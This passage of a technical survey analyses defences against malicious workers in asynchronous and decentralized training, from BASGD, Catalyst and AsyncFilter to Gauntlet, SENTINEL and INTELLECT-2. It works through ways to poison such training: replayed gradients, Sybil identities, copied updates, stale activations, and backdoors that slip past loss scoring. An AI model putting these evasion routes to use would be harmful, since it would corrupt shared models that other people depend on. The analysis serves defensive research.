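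None of the five methods checks whether it has seen an update before. AsyncDefender gives a repeated update about the same weight as long as the model's direction has changed little. Zeno++ and AFLGuard accept repeats until the server recomputes v. Suppose v is 2, computed at w = 2, the learning rate is 0.2, and the server recomputes v after every ten updates. An attacker replays a genuine gradient of 5 ten times. Zeno++ shortens each copy to 2, and the model ends at −2, as far from the minimum as before. AFLGuard with λ = 1.5 applies the copies at full length, and the model ends at −8. Ten fresh gradients would have taken the model to 0.21. With either method, the next v points the other way, so the server rejects further copies.

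In SecureAFL, an exact repeat makes the ratio's numerator zero, so the whole ratio is zero if the worker has downloaded a new version in the meantime. The filter sets only an upper limit on the ratio, so it accepts the repeat. This follows from the published formula, but Gao and colleagues did not test it. They also don't define the ratio for two updates from the same version, where a repeat would give 0/0.

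One repeat does little harm, because it fills only its sender's place in the median. Many repeats could do more, because each adds a zero ratio and so lowers the 80th percentile. If a share z of all recorded ratios is zero, the filter rejects about 0.2/(1 − z) of honest updates, which is 25% when z is 20% and 40% when z is 50%. When z reaches 80%, the limit drops to zero and the filter rejects practically every honest update. Malicious workers that make up 30% of the total would reach 80% by reporting ten times as often as the others. The server would then train almost entirely on estimates, which gave an error rate of 41% even without an attack. Kardam has a similar weakness. Damaskinos and colleagues note in a proof that the best attack on it is to send gradients with tiny ratios, so that the filter rejects honest workers instead. With ten workers, three of them malicious, this would leave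 only four useful ones. Kardam's frequency filter at least prevents a few workers from supplying most of the accepted updates.

A lower limit on the ratio would catch exact repeats, but not a careful attacker. A worker knows which two versions of the model it downloaded, so it can calculate how much to change its update to produce any ratio.

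## Defences that collect updates before judging them

A server that collects several updates before changing the model can compare them, so it can again use the median and other robust rules. However, honest updates in a buffer still come from different versions of the model, which PoiSAFL exploits. A plain buffer also lets one fast worker fill several of its places.

### BASGD: a separate buffer for each group of workers

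*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) introduced BASGD, which deals with the second problem. The server keeps B buffers and assigns each worker to one of them.

1. The server numbers the workers from 0. A gradient from worker s goes into buffer s mod B, the remainder when s is divided by B.
2. Each buffer holds the average of the gradients it has received since the last change to the model.
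3. The server immediately sends the newest model back to the worker, so no worker has to wait.
4. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the B averages, uses it as the step and empties the buffers.

The next example has 15 workers and five buffers, and the true gradient is about 2. Worker 3 is malicious and sends −46 nine times.

| Buffer | Workers | Gradients received | Average |
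|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 5, 10 | 1.8, 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1, 6, 11 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2, 7, 12 | 1.8, 2.2, 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 13 | 2.0 and nine times −46 | −41.2 |
| 4 | 4, 9, 14 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The median of the five averages is 2.0. The median of the 17 individual gradients would have been −46, because nine of them are malicious. Worker 3's gradients go into only one buffer, no matter how often it reports.

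Several malicious workers can control the median if together they reach a majority of the buffers. Workers 1, 2 and 3 reach three of the five, whereas workers 3, 8 and 13 all share one. In the worst case, r malicious workers reach r buffers, so the recommended number of buffers for the median is B = 2r + 1. Each Sybil identity counts as a separate worker, and under the numbering rule someone who registers three identities in a row gets three different buffers.

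The server cannot update the model while any buffer is empty. If the model has not changed for a set time, the server therefore empties all the buffers and evenly reassigns the workers that have recently responded. This discards the gradients already collected, and it helps only if at least B workers respond, one for each buffer. With B = 2r + 1, r malicious workers can stop training by staying silent unless there are at least 3r + 1 workers in total.

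The researchers tested BASGD with 30 workers on CIFAR-10 and on a small language model. Three or six workers were malicious, and the server had 10 or 15 buffers. BASGD withstood random noise and gradients reversed and multiplied by 10. It did less well against LIE and the *Fall of Empires* attack, which both use knowledge of the honest updates. On the language task, BASGD with the trimmed mean did slightly worse than Kardam under these two attacks. The variant BASGDm, in which workers send momentum instead of single gradients, beat Kardam on that task with every robust rule tested. Momentum makes honest updates more alike, as in MoNNA.

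BASGDm added little computation. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1,172 seconds with plain asynchronous SGD, 1,191 to 1,289 with BASGDm and more than 1,520 with Kardam. But without an attack, accuracy fell as the number of buffers increased.

The convergence proof allows a fixed error to remain however long training lasts. It also requires r to cover heavily delayed workers as well as malicious ones, so each very slow honest worker reduces the number of attackers that can be tolerated.

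### Catalyst: waiting for updates on the newest version

Catalyst, the algorithm Cox and his co-authors present in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, restores a common version for each comparison. Gao and colleagues list it among semi-asynchronous methods.

1. The server records which version each worker has and accepts one update per worker and version. A worker that has already reported on the newest version waits for the next one.
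2. The server waits until 2f + 1 workers have reported on the newest version. It then shortens every change that is longer than the median length.
3. It groups the updates by direction, keeps the largest group and averages it.
4. A late update joins the earlier updates from its own version, and the server groups that whole set again. If the late update passes, it contributes to the next version with a reduced weight.

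The server weights equally late updates by their number, divided by the number of workers and by how many versions late they are. With 40 workers, five updates that are one version late get a combined weight of 0.125, and five that are four versions late get 0.03. The server multiplies this weight by a learning rate. In the tests, it discarded updates more than four versions late. The published formula subtracts the late contribution instead of adding it, which would reverse the late workers' progress, so the minus sign is probably a mistake.

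Accepting one update per version prevents flooding and accidental double counting, but not deliberate replays. Fast workers also have to wait, so they lose some of the benefit of asynchrony.

Cox and colleagues tested Catalyst with 40 workers, ten of them malicious. The table shows accuracy after a fixed time. Some of the FedAsync and Kardam runs under attack stopped early.

| Method | Digits, no attack | Digits, gradients reversed and multiplied by 10 | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, same attack |
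|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAsync | 62.1% | 10.0% | 50.4% | 10.0% |
| Kardam | 92.0% | 36.0% | 64.8% | 10.1% |
| BASGD | 66.9% | 82.0% | 42.8% | 39.3% |
| Catalyst | 89.4% | 92.0% | 64.6% | 68.7% |

Catalyst also limited a backdoor to 0.5% of marked digits, compared with 12.7% for Kardam and 34.4% for BASGD.

Oddly, BASGD did better on the digits with attackers than without, probably because the number of buffers was 2f + 1. With f = 0, BASGD has a single buffer and becomes plain asynchronous SGD. Similarly, Catalyst needed only two updates per version without attackers but 21 with them. The columns without an attack therefore do not measure how much the defences hinder training when an operator prepares for ten attackers.

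The workers' speeds were also fairly similar. Computing times averaged 100 seconds with a standard deviation of 20, so about 95% of workers took between 60 and 140 seconds. If speeds varied as much as those of the phones in Meta's system, a limit of four versions would exclude many workers.

In another test with 60 workers, Catalyst's accuracy hardly changed as the malicious share rose to about 45%. But at that share 27 workers are malicious, so the server needs 55 updates. Only 33 workers are honest, so training can continue only if at least 22 attackers also send updates. The paper's text puts the minimum at 2f + 1 workers for f attackers, while its comparison of methods gives more than 3f, which is the safer figure.

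### Grouping late updates by version

*Sageflow* (Park, Han and colleagues) uses a fixed deadline instead of a fixed number of updates. At each deadline, the server takes all the models that have arrived and sorts them by the version they started from. Models that miss the deadline join a later round.

The server tests each model on public data of its own. It first rejects models whose predictions are too uncertain, as measured by entropy. Within each group, it then gives worker k a weight proportional to

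mₖ / (loss of model k)^δ

where mₖ is the number of training examples the worker holds and δ sets how strongly loss counts. If three workers have equal amounts of data, losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 5, and δ = 1, the third gets 4.8% of the weight. With δ = 2 it gets 0.5%. Finally, the server averages the groups, giving older ones less weight, and mixes the result into the current model.

The two tests catch different attacks. In an experiment on clothing images, models with reversed and shrunken weights made uncertain predictions but had ordinary losses, while models trained on false labels made confident predictions but had high losses. Neither test requires most workers to be honest. However, the server needs public data about 1% to 2% the size of the whole dataset, and must run every model it receives on that data. An honest worker with rare data may also lose most of its influence, because its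 model may have a high loss on public data that lack such examples.

Another weakness of the published formula is that a model alone in its group gets the group's full weight, whatever its loss, because the weights within each group add up to 1. Suppose nine honest workers have fresh models and one malicious worker has a model from the previous version. If all hold the same amount of data and a group's weight is inversely proportional to its age, counted from 1, the malicious model gets 0.5/9.5, or about 5%. Park and colleagues set no limit on a model's length, so the attacker could make up for the small weight by enlarging its change about 20 times, as long as the model's predictions remain confident. Workers also report the version number themselves, so an attacker could choose a group with no honest members unless the server checks the number against its records.

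AsyncFilter (Kang and Li, 2024) needs no data on the server. For each staleness level, it keeps a running average of the updates and measures how far each new update is from that average. It then groups the updates into three clusters by distance, accepts the closest cluster, rejects the farthest and lets the middle one contribute later. In most of Kang and Li's tests, the server waited for 40 of 100 workers and accepted updates with a staleness below 20.

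The middle cluster is meant to protect honest workers with unusual data. Suppose the distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.6, where 0.9 belongs to such a worker and 1.6 to an attacker. With two clusters, 0.9 and 1.6 end up together and the server rejects both. With three, it rejects only 1.6. But the server always rejects the highest cluster, so if the attacker is absent, it rejects the honest worker at 0.9.

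The next table compares the accuracy of models trained with FedBuff, which has no defence, and with AsyncFilter. Twenty of the 100 workers were malicious. MinSum is similar to MinMax, but it limits the sum of the squared distances to honest updates instead of the largest distance.

| Dataset | No attack | Reversed updates | LIE | MinMax | MinSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.0% → 97.2% | 86.6% → 93.0% | 96.9% → 95.6% | 89.0% → 93.9% | 97.4% → 97.3% |
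| Clothing images | 86.5% → 85.3% | 72.2% → 79.1% | 86.2% → 83.1% | 77.4% → 81.0% | 65.9% → 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% → 84.8% | 70.3% → 76.2% | 52.0% → 60.2% | 84.7% → 83.8% | 85.2% → 85.6% |
| CINIC-10 | 56.0% → 53.4% | 10.0% → 49.2% | 26.3% → 53.2% | 17.3% → 56.8% | 51.3% → 52.3% |

AsyncFilter helped most against the strongest attacks and lowered accuracy by up to three points when an attack was weak or absent. Differences of a few points may be random, since on CINIC-10 the filter did better under the MinMax attack than without an attack.

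With 40 malicious workers, AsyncFilter raised accuracy on CINIC-10 from 10% to 38.1% under reversed updates but lowered it from 51.7% to 46.9% under MinSum. When workers held extremely uneven clothing data, it raised accuracy from 10% to 30.7% under reversed updates but lowered it under LIE and MinSum. In both settings, the filter prevented complete failure under reversed updates but did not restore normal accuracy.

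### Limiting malicious updates instead of malicious workers

Dahan and Levy avoid waiting altogether by combining each worker's latest update, weighted by the number of updates that worker has sent. Their method requires the malicious share of all updates, λ, to stay below one half.

For example, suppose A has sent six updates, B three, C one and a malicious worker M four. Their latest updates are 2, 3, 4 and −10. The honest workers' average, weighted by the number of updates each has sent, is 2.5. To find the weighted median of all four values, the server adds up the weights from the lowest value upwards until the sum passes 7, half the total weight of 14. The sum is 4 after −10 and 10 after 2, so the weighted median is 2. A second step then discards the updates furthest from 2 until it has removed a share λ of the weight, here 4 of 14. This removes M's update, and the weighted average of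 the rest is 2.5.

An attacker can also stay close to the honest updates, so the result is not always exact. Dahan and Levy measure the possible error with a constant c. The expected squared distance between the rule's output and the honest weighted average must be at most c times the variance of the honest updates. For the weighted median,

c = (1 + λ / (1 − 2λ))²

This is 1 for λ = 0, about 1.3 for λ = 0.1, 3.1 for λ = 0.3 and 9 for λ = 0.4. Apart from a constant factor, the second step multiplies c by λ, so the error disappears when there are no malicious updates.

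After T updates from m workers, the expected gap between the loss reached and the lowest possible loss is, up to a constant factor, at most

(GD + LD² τ̄ √(1 + c)) / T + Dσ √(1 + cm) / √T

D is the width of the region of allowed weights, L is how fast the gradient can change, and G is the length of the gradient at the optimum. τ̄ is the largest worker delay at each step, averaged over training. σ measures the noise in the gradients and also grows if workers' delays are irregular.

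Quadrupling the number of updates cuts the first term to a quarter and the second to a half. Average delay appears only in the first term, so it matters less as training continues. Malicious updates increase both terms through c, but the whole error still falls towards zero, which it does not in the proof for BASGD.

The bound holds under strict conditions:

- The loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. The losses of neural networks do not satisfy this.
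- All honest workers draw their data from the same distribution.
- No worker's longest delay is more than a fixed multiple of its shortest, and delays do not depend on the data.
- Malicious updates make up at most a share λ of all updates at every point in training. Since λ is below one half, neither of the first two updates can be malicious.

Nothing in the algorithm enforces the last condition.

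The method also needs extra computation and memory. Workers use a special form of momentum that requires them to compute two gradients per batch, one at the new version of the model and one at the version they had before. The server stores one update per worker, which takes about 200 gigabytes for 50 workers and a billion weights. In experiments with small neural networks, ordinary momentum worked about as well, although the proof does not cover it.

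### How many updates to wait for

A server that waits for more updates can compare them better but changes the model less often. The next table assumes 100 workers, 20 of them malicious. Each worker can supply only one of the collected updates, but the malicious workers always report first. The third column applies to the collected updates the limit f/(n − 2f), which Bareilles and colleagues proved for robust rules.

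| Updates collected | Malicious share | Lowest guaranteed error of any robust rule, relative to honest variance | Honest workers not included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 49% | 20 | 59 |
| 60 | 33% | 1 | 40 |
| 80 | 25% | 0.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 20% | 0.33 | 0 |

Collecting the minimum of 2f + 1 updates, here 41, gives a very weak guarantee. As with peers, the server can safely wait for at most n − f updates, here 80. Under these assumptions, half of the 40 updates in AsyncFilter's buffer could be malicious, but Kang and Li chose the malicious workers at random, so those workers were not especially fast.

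Waiting for more updates can add little time. If all 40 workers start together and have the computing times from the Catalyst tests, the first 21 finish after about 100 seconds, the first 30 after about 112 and all 40 after about 143. Waiting for 30 updates instead of 21 would take 12% longer and reduce the largest possible malicious share from 48% to 33%. If some workers are 100 times slower than others, the extra wait could be far longer.

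BASGD needs more updates than it has buffers, because several may arrive for one buffer while another is still empty. If they arrive in random order, the average number needed is

B (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/B)

which is about 11 for five buffers, 29 for ten and 77 for 21. The extra gradients reduce noise within their buffers, but the model still takes only one step.

Small groups of updates can miss rare data held by slow workers. Cox and colleagues compared Catalyst with a variant of FLAME, the synchronous method Catalyst builds on, that did not use late updates. The variant did worse when f was small relative to the number of workers. With f = 1 and 40 workers, for example, three updates are enough to create a new model version, and the other 37 workers are late.

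Late updates also have to pass the filter. Catalyst keeps only the largest group, so it depends on honest updates pointing in similar directions. If 10 of 21 updates are malicious and nearly identical, and the 11 honest ones split into two groups because they come from different data, the malicious group is the largest. The server could require the chosen group to contain a majority of the updates, but then no group in this example would qualify.

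### Independent tests

Gao and colleagues retested BASGD and Sageflow in 2026 while evaluating their own method, SecureAFL. Ten of 50 workers were malicious. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Measure | Plain asynchronous SGD | BASGD | Sageflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, no attack | 22% | 29% | 28% |
| Error, false labels | 37% | 39% | 48% |
| Error, reversed gradients | 48% | 42% | 58% |
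| Error, random noise | 80% | 81% | 83% |
| Error, MinMax | 84% | 88% | 85% |
| Success of a scaled-up backdoor | 100% | 97% | 100% |

On this dataset, BASGD did better than no defence in only two of the six rows, and Sageflow in none. BASGD did better on some other tasks, such as Tiny-ImageNet, where its error under random noise was 64%, compared with 98% for plain SGD. Its error on clothing images rose rapidly as the maximum delay increased from 5 to 50 versions.

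These results conflict with those of Cox and colleagues, who tested BASGD on handwritten digits with 10 to 100 workers, 30% of them malicious, and found accuracy above 85%. The number of buffers may explain part of the difference. Ten malicious workers require 21 buffers, and with that many, each step needs about 77 updates. If each of the 30,000 training rounds delivered one update, BASGD would have taken only about 390 steps, probably too few to reduce the error to 29%. This suggests that the test either used fewer buffers, which would leave the median without its guarantee, or counted rounds differently.

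Sageflow may also have been at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues classify it as a method that processes single updates, although Park and colleagues designed it for batches. If the server gave it one model at a time, each group contained only one model, so the weighting by loss had no effect. Sageflow withstood the older attacks well in the tests by Pang and colleagues, where it received batches.

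No independent group seems to have tested Catalyst or AsyncFilter, and the evidence for both comes from small models, with at most 100 workers in the attack tests.

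## How open training runs over the internet screen late and copied updates

Researchers have tested most of these defences only on small models in simulations. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models with billions of weights on machines that strangers connect over the internet. Some of these runs pay workers for useful work, which gives them a reason to cheat that is absent in simulations.

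### Gauntlet's rounds and deadlines

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Gauntlet, a scoring system that decides which updates enter the model and how much each worker earns. A machine called the validator does the scoring. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays contributors in its own tokens. Anyone can register, with any hardware.

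Training runs in fixed-length rounds. Each round ends with a short window in which every worker must upload its pseudo-gradient to its own cloud storage. The validator compares the upload time with the blockchain's clock and ignores anything early or late. All workers then download the selected updates and apply them to their own copies of the model, so they should start the next round from the same version.

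Everyone can read everyone else's storage, so a worker can copy an update and post it as its own before the window closes. A short window makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

The validator also checks whether each worker really has the current version. Along with its update, a worker sends two values from each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix in a layer). From these N values the validator computes

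SyncScore = (1/(αN)) · Σ |θᵢ(validator) − θᵢ(worker)|

where θᵢ is one of the weights and α is the learning rate. Gauntlet keeps only the sign of the combined update, so each round moves every weight up or down by α. Dividing by α therefore turns the difference into a rough number of missed rounds. A worker fails if its score is above 3.

The score can be much lower than the number of rounds a worker has missed. If a worker misses four rounds, a weight that moved the same way each time adds 4 to the sum before averaging, but one that moved up twice and down twice adds nothing. If all the directions were random, the average score would be 1.5 after four missed rounds and would not exceed 3 until the worker had missed 15. Real updates are probably somewhere between moving the same way every round and moving at random.

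A dishonest worker can also use a current copy of the model for this check and compute its update from an old one. The formula tests the values the worker reports, but nothing ensures that they come from the model used to compute the update. FedAsync has the same problem with version numbers.

### The loss score and the test for copied work

For a few randomly chosen workers in each round, the validator measures how much the update Δ improves the model on some text D:

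LossScore(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

L is the loss, and β is a step size, set smaller than the learning rate because a single worker's update is noisier than the combined one. A positive score means the update helps. *Zeno++* starts from almost the same test, but its server needs trusted data that resemble the workers' private data. Training a language model on public web text avoids this difficulty, since the validator can use the same text as the workers.

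The scores vary widely from round to round, even for a worker that does the same thing every time. Lidin and colleagues found that the ranking of workers within a round was more reliable. The validator therefore uses OpenSkill, a system for rating players in games, to convert these rankings into a long-term rating for each worker.

A copy of a good update has the same loss score as the original. To detect copies, Gauntlet assigns each worker its own portion of text for each round, and the validator compares the update's effect on this text with its effect on random text:

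μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · sign[LossScore(Δ, assigned text) − LossScore(Δ, random text)]

The sign is +1 or −1, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly μ changes. An update usually helps most on the text it was trained on. If this holds 90% of the time for an honest worker, its μ will average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A copied update was trained on another worker's text, so it should help equally on both samples, and the copier's μ should average about 0.

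Unlike a fingerprint of the update, this test still works if the copier changes a few numbers. It should also catch a worker that replays its own old updates, because the assigned text changes every round. However, someone who registers ten identities could train one update on all ten assigned portions of text and submit it under each identity. Each copy would probably pass, so the same genuine work would count ten times.

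A worker's final score is μ times its rating. Each time the worker fails the synchronisation check, misses the window or sends the wrong format, the validator multiplies μ by 0.75. Three failures reduce the score to about 42% (0.75³) of what it was.

In the main run, only the 15 highest-scoring workers contributed to the next update, each with a weight of 1/15. A worker's pay is proportional to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score in the group, so a worker 3 points above the lowest earns nine times as much as one 1 point above it. Lidin and colleagues chose this payment rule to encourage people to put all their hardware behind one identity instead of registering many weak ones.

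### Gaps in Gauntlet

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may not affect any of the scores, and that a worker can send one harmful update before its score falls. The second weakness is serious because the validator could run the loss tests on only five workers per round. If 15 workers take part and the validator picks five at random each round, a given worker has a 13% chance of going five rounds without a loss test. An attacker could also build up a good score by working honestly first.

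To limit the damage, Gauntlet scales all updates to the same length before combining them. Without this step, a single worker could send an enormous update and determine the sign of every weight's change. An attacker can still reverse a weight's change where the honest updates nearly cancel, but no weight moves by more than α in a round. Lidin and colleagues report that the scaling greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine workers in practice, but give no figures.

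A backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase is an example of the first weakness. It hardly changes the loss on random text, so an update containing it could get as good a loss score as an honest update.

Gauntlet also relies on one trusted validator. Several validators can score workers, but the one with the largest token deposit supplies the official copy of the model and the list of 15 contributors.

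### Two runs with anonymous workers

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. The model did about as well on standard tests as one trained conventionally with the same number of workers. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text, both scored 51.0%.

In another experiment, a worker was paused for three rounds to simulate lateness and then continued from its outdated model. Its rating soon fell below that of a normal worker. The loss test can therefore detect lateness that the synchronisation score might miss, but this worker did not try to hide it.

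In an earlier version of the system, workers and validators could hold slightly different models. Lidin and colleagues abandoned this because they could not tell whether a poor loss score came from a poor update or from the difference between the models. They concluded that a shared version of the model is critical for comparing workers, which is a reason not to use Gauntlet for fully asynchronous training.

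*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, much larger run, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text (words or parts of words). Each worker needed at least eight high-end graphics processors (GPUs). In every round, workers trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, which they compressed by a factor of more than 146.

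Workers in this run uploaded asynchronously, each sending its update to its own storage when it was ready. The validator fetched and scored the updates without coordinating the workers. Aggregation was still synchronous, with fixed rounds, a deadline and a shared starting version, so the system in effect had a barrier with a time limit. A slow worker could not contribute late, so it had to train on less data or miss the round.

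On average, 24.4 workers submitted an update in each round and 16.9 of them contributed to the model, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 different workers contributed over the run. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, an older model that Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B.

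These results show that anonymous workers with a financial reason to cheat can train a useful model together. They are weaker evidence of resistance to attack, because neither run included a planned attack by known attackers. In Covenant-72B, about 30% of submitted updates didn't enter the model, but this figure combines suspected copies, poor work and updates above the limit of 20. Nobody knows how many copies got through. Workers who cheat for payment also have different motives from saboteurs, because they need their updates to look useful in every round, while a saboteur might be satisfied with a single harmful one.

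### Pipelines and their intermediate values

Gauntlet requires each worker to hold the whole model, which rules out ordinary computers for large models. Pipeline training avoids this by giving each worker only a few consecutive layers, called a stage. Each stage sends its output, a long list of numbers called activations, to the next stage and receives back gradients that show how this output should have differed.

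A malicious worker in a pipeline can corrupt these intermediate values, and the damage spreads to every later stage. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, explain why robust aggregation doesn't help. With a single pipeline, a stage receives values only from the stage before it, so it has no other values to compare them with or include in a median. They instead had a second worker repeat the computation and compared the results. This can catch any false value if one of the two workers is honest, but it uses half of the computers for checking.

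Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, avoid the duplication. They run several copies of the pipeline side by side and place a trusted machine, the verifier, between consecutive stages. The copies process different text, so their activations are never equal, but honest activations should still look statistically similar. For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average m of the activations h from its d workers:

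m(t) = 0.9 m(t−1) + 0.1 · (1/d) · [h₁(t) + … + h_d(t)]

It keeps a similar average for the gradients, with 0.8 and 0.2 as the weights. When a worker sends new values, the verifier measures their distance from the running average in four ways, such as the mean absolute difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign. It flags the worker if any of the four distances is unusual compared with recent honest ones:

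|distance − median| ≥ k (q₃ − q₁)

Here q₁ and q₃ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of recent distances. The factor k starts at 1.5, and the verifier adjusts it to keep false alarms rare. For example, if the quartiles are 0.8 and 1.2 and the median is 1.0, the verifier flags any distance of at least 1.6 or at most 0.4. The lower limit prevents a worker from passing by sending back the running average.

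The verifier bans a worker after five violations. It removes one violation from the record after 100 clean steps, so that an honest worker can recover from occasional false alarms. When it flags a worker, it also alerts the verifiers further along the pipeline, which might otherwise flag honest workers whose output is wrong only because their input was wrong.

### Resending values from earlier steps

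In one attack that Dolatabadi and colleagues tested, a malicious worker resends the values it sent k steps earlier instead of computing new ones. As with replayed gradients, signatures and message numbers offer no protection when the worker itself resends old values.

Resending activations from 100 steps ago is probably more harmful than resending an old gradient to a server. The old gradient was at least correct for an earlier version of the model, but the old activations come from different text, so the later stages learn to predict the current text from unrelated text.

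The main experiments used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, split into 16 stages with eight workers each, two of them malicious. The next table shows losses converted to perplexity. Precision is the share of flagged workers that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious workers that SENTINEL flagged.

| Attack | Perplexity without SENTINEL | Perplexity with SENTINEL | Precision | Recall | Average steps until ban |
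|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 45 to 46 | – | – | – |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 2,150 | 47 | 89% | 100% | 13 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 25,800 | 46 | 100% | 100% | 7 |
| Activations set to zero | 128,000 | 45 | 100% | 100% | 7 |
| Gradients reversed | 49 | 49 | 0% | 0% | Never |
| Signs of 1% of gradient values flipped | 54 | 54 | 0% | 0% | Never |

Without a defence, old values ruined the model, but SENTINEL caught every worker that sent them and brought perplexity back almost to normal. It missed some of the other attacks entirely. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do little harm. The last two rows partly support this, although a rise in perplexity from 46 to 54 is not negligible. The tests were also fairly gentle, since only a quarter of the attackers, or about 6% of all workers, sent false values at any one time.

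The verifier needs the running average. When it compared activations only with the current step's average, it flagged more than three honest workers for every attacker, and perplexity rose to about 520 under the delay attack. A one-step average is noisier and includes the attackers' own values.

Results were less consistent on other set-ups.

| Model and workers | Attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
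| 0.6 billion parameters, 256 workers | Activations from 100 steps earlier | 86% | 100% |
| 1.2 billion parameters, 64 workers | Activations from 100 steps earlier | 37.5% | 100% |
| 4 billion parameters, 176 workers | Mixture of attacks on activations | 95% | 69% |

For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, detection had exactly the same precision and recall as flagging every worker in the attacked stages, where attackers made up 37.5% of each stage's workers. Dolatabadi and colleagues say that this case needs improvement. The largest model ended with a loss of 3.71, close to the 3.67 of a model trained without attackers, even though nearly a third of the attackers escaped detection.

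SENTINEL also depends on several assumptions. The operator must control the verifiers and the first and last layers, and must run the first 1,000 steps with honest workers only. Fewer than half of the workers in any stage may be malicious. If the operator assigns workers to stages at random, p stages with d workers each meet this last condition with probability at least 1 − ε as long as the number of malicious workers is at most

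dp/2 − p √((d/2) ln(p/ε))

With 16 stages of 100 workers, the formula allows 528 of the 1,600 workers (33%) to be malicious at 95% certainty. The main experiments used only eight workers per stage, for which the formula gives a negative number and therefore no guarantee.

SENTINEL doesn't check the averaging of weight gradients between copies of the same stage, and Dolatabadi and colleagues leave backdoors to future work. In an asynchronous pipeline, honest workers would use slightly different versions of their layers. This would probably increase the distances measured for honest workers and make attacks harder to detect, much as late updates do in PoiSAFL.

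### Reinforcement learning with samples from older versions

After a language model has learned from text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the trainer changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers usually takes most of the computing power, and it is easy to distribute because it needs little communication. When it is distributed, workers send samples, each consisting of a problem, an answer and a score, to a central trainer that computes the gradients.

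Staleness affects samples differently from gradients. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measures a sample's delay from the model version that generated it. An old gradient may point the wrong way, but the trainer computes a fresh gradient from an old sample, and a correct answer in that sample is still correct. However, the current model might rarely generate such an answer, which would make the sample less useful for improving it.

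In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues used this approach to train a model with 32 billion parameters. Anyone could contribute samples, while the trainer ran on trusted machines. Sending each new version of the model to the workers took 14 minutes on average, so the trainer normally used samples two steps old. In a preliminary test on a smaller model, delays of up to four steps did not reduce the rewards the model earned.

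Longer delays can still make training fail. In Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO-2*, remote machines label each sample with the version v that wrote it, and the trainer at version v(t) accepts the sample only if

v ≥ v(t) − S

With S = 6, for example, a trainer at version 100 accepts samples from version 94 onwards. Training an 8-billion-parameter model was stable for S up to 6 but diverged at S = 11. Song and colleagues also cite a proof that old samples distort the gradient in proportion to S times the learning rate, so longer delays call for a lower learning rate, as they do with late gradients.

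INTELLECT-2's successor, described in *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), went back to a single cluster of 512 GPUs. Its machines switch to a new version of the model while generating an answer, so one sample may contain text from several versions. Without these mid-answer switches, each training step took more than twice as long. The system discards samples generated by more than eight versions.

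The trainer also divides each token's probability under the current model by its probability when a machine generated it, and ignores the token if the ratio is below 0.5 or above 5. For example, a token whose probability has fallen from 20% to 5% has a ratio of 0.25, so the trainer ignores it even if the sample is only one version old.

| System | Who writes the samples | Age limit | Check on the version |
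|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | Anyone | Usually two steps; servers offer only the last five versions | Proof of which weights the worker used |
| ECHO-2 | Remote machines | S steps, set by the operator | Label supplied by the worker |
| INTELLECT-3 | The developer's own cluster | Eight versions per sample | None needed against strangers |

### Proving which version wrote a sample

An age limit works only if samples are labelled with the correct version. A worker might use an old version to avoid a download, or a smaller model to save money, and label the sample as new. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore required a proof called TOPLOC. For every 32 tokens, the worker stores a short code computed from the model's internal values. A trusted validator later runs the finished answer through the version the worker should have used and compares the codes. Checking can be up to 100 times faster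 than writing the answer, because the validator can process all the tokens together, while the worker has to write them one at a time. The validator saves more time by checking only a random selection of samples.

The proof has to tolerate small numerical differences between types of GPU, so it might not distinguish versions that are nearly the same. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of a model's weights, in the 16-bit format used for writing answers, don't change in a single optimiser step. Over 98% are still the same after eight steps, the number between successive versions of INTELLECT-2. Confusing neighbouring versions would probably do little harm, because delays of four steps made no difference in the test. A much older version would be more harmful, but it should be easier to recognise. In their own live run, Miahi and Belilovsky used a different proof, grail, to reject samples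 from outdated or altered versions.

They also reduced the delay itself by sending workers only the weights that had changed, which made each download more than 100 times smaller. At that rate, INTELLECT-2's 14-minute transfer would take about 8 seconds.

A further check in INTELLECT-2 concerns who wrote the sample. The worker cannot choose its own problems. A random number generator picks them, starting from

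seed = worker's address × step + number of samples files already submitted in this step

If a worker's address is 1,234 and it has already submitted two files in step 50, the seed is 61,702. In step 51, its first seed is 62,934, which selects different problems. The validator repeats the calculation, so a worker can't pick easy problems, resend its old answers or submit another worker's answers as its own. If a file fails any check, the worker loses its place in the run and part of its deposit.

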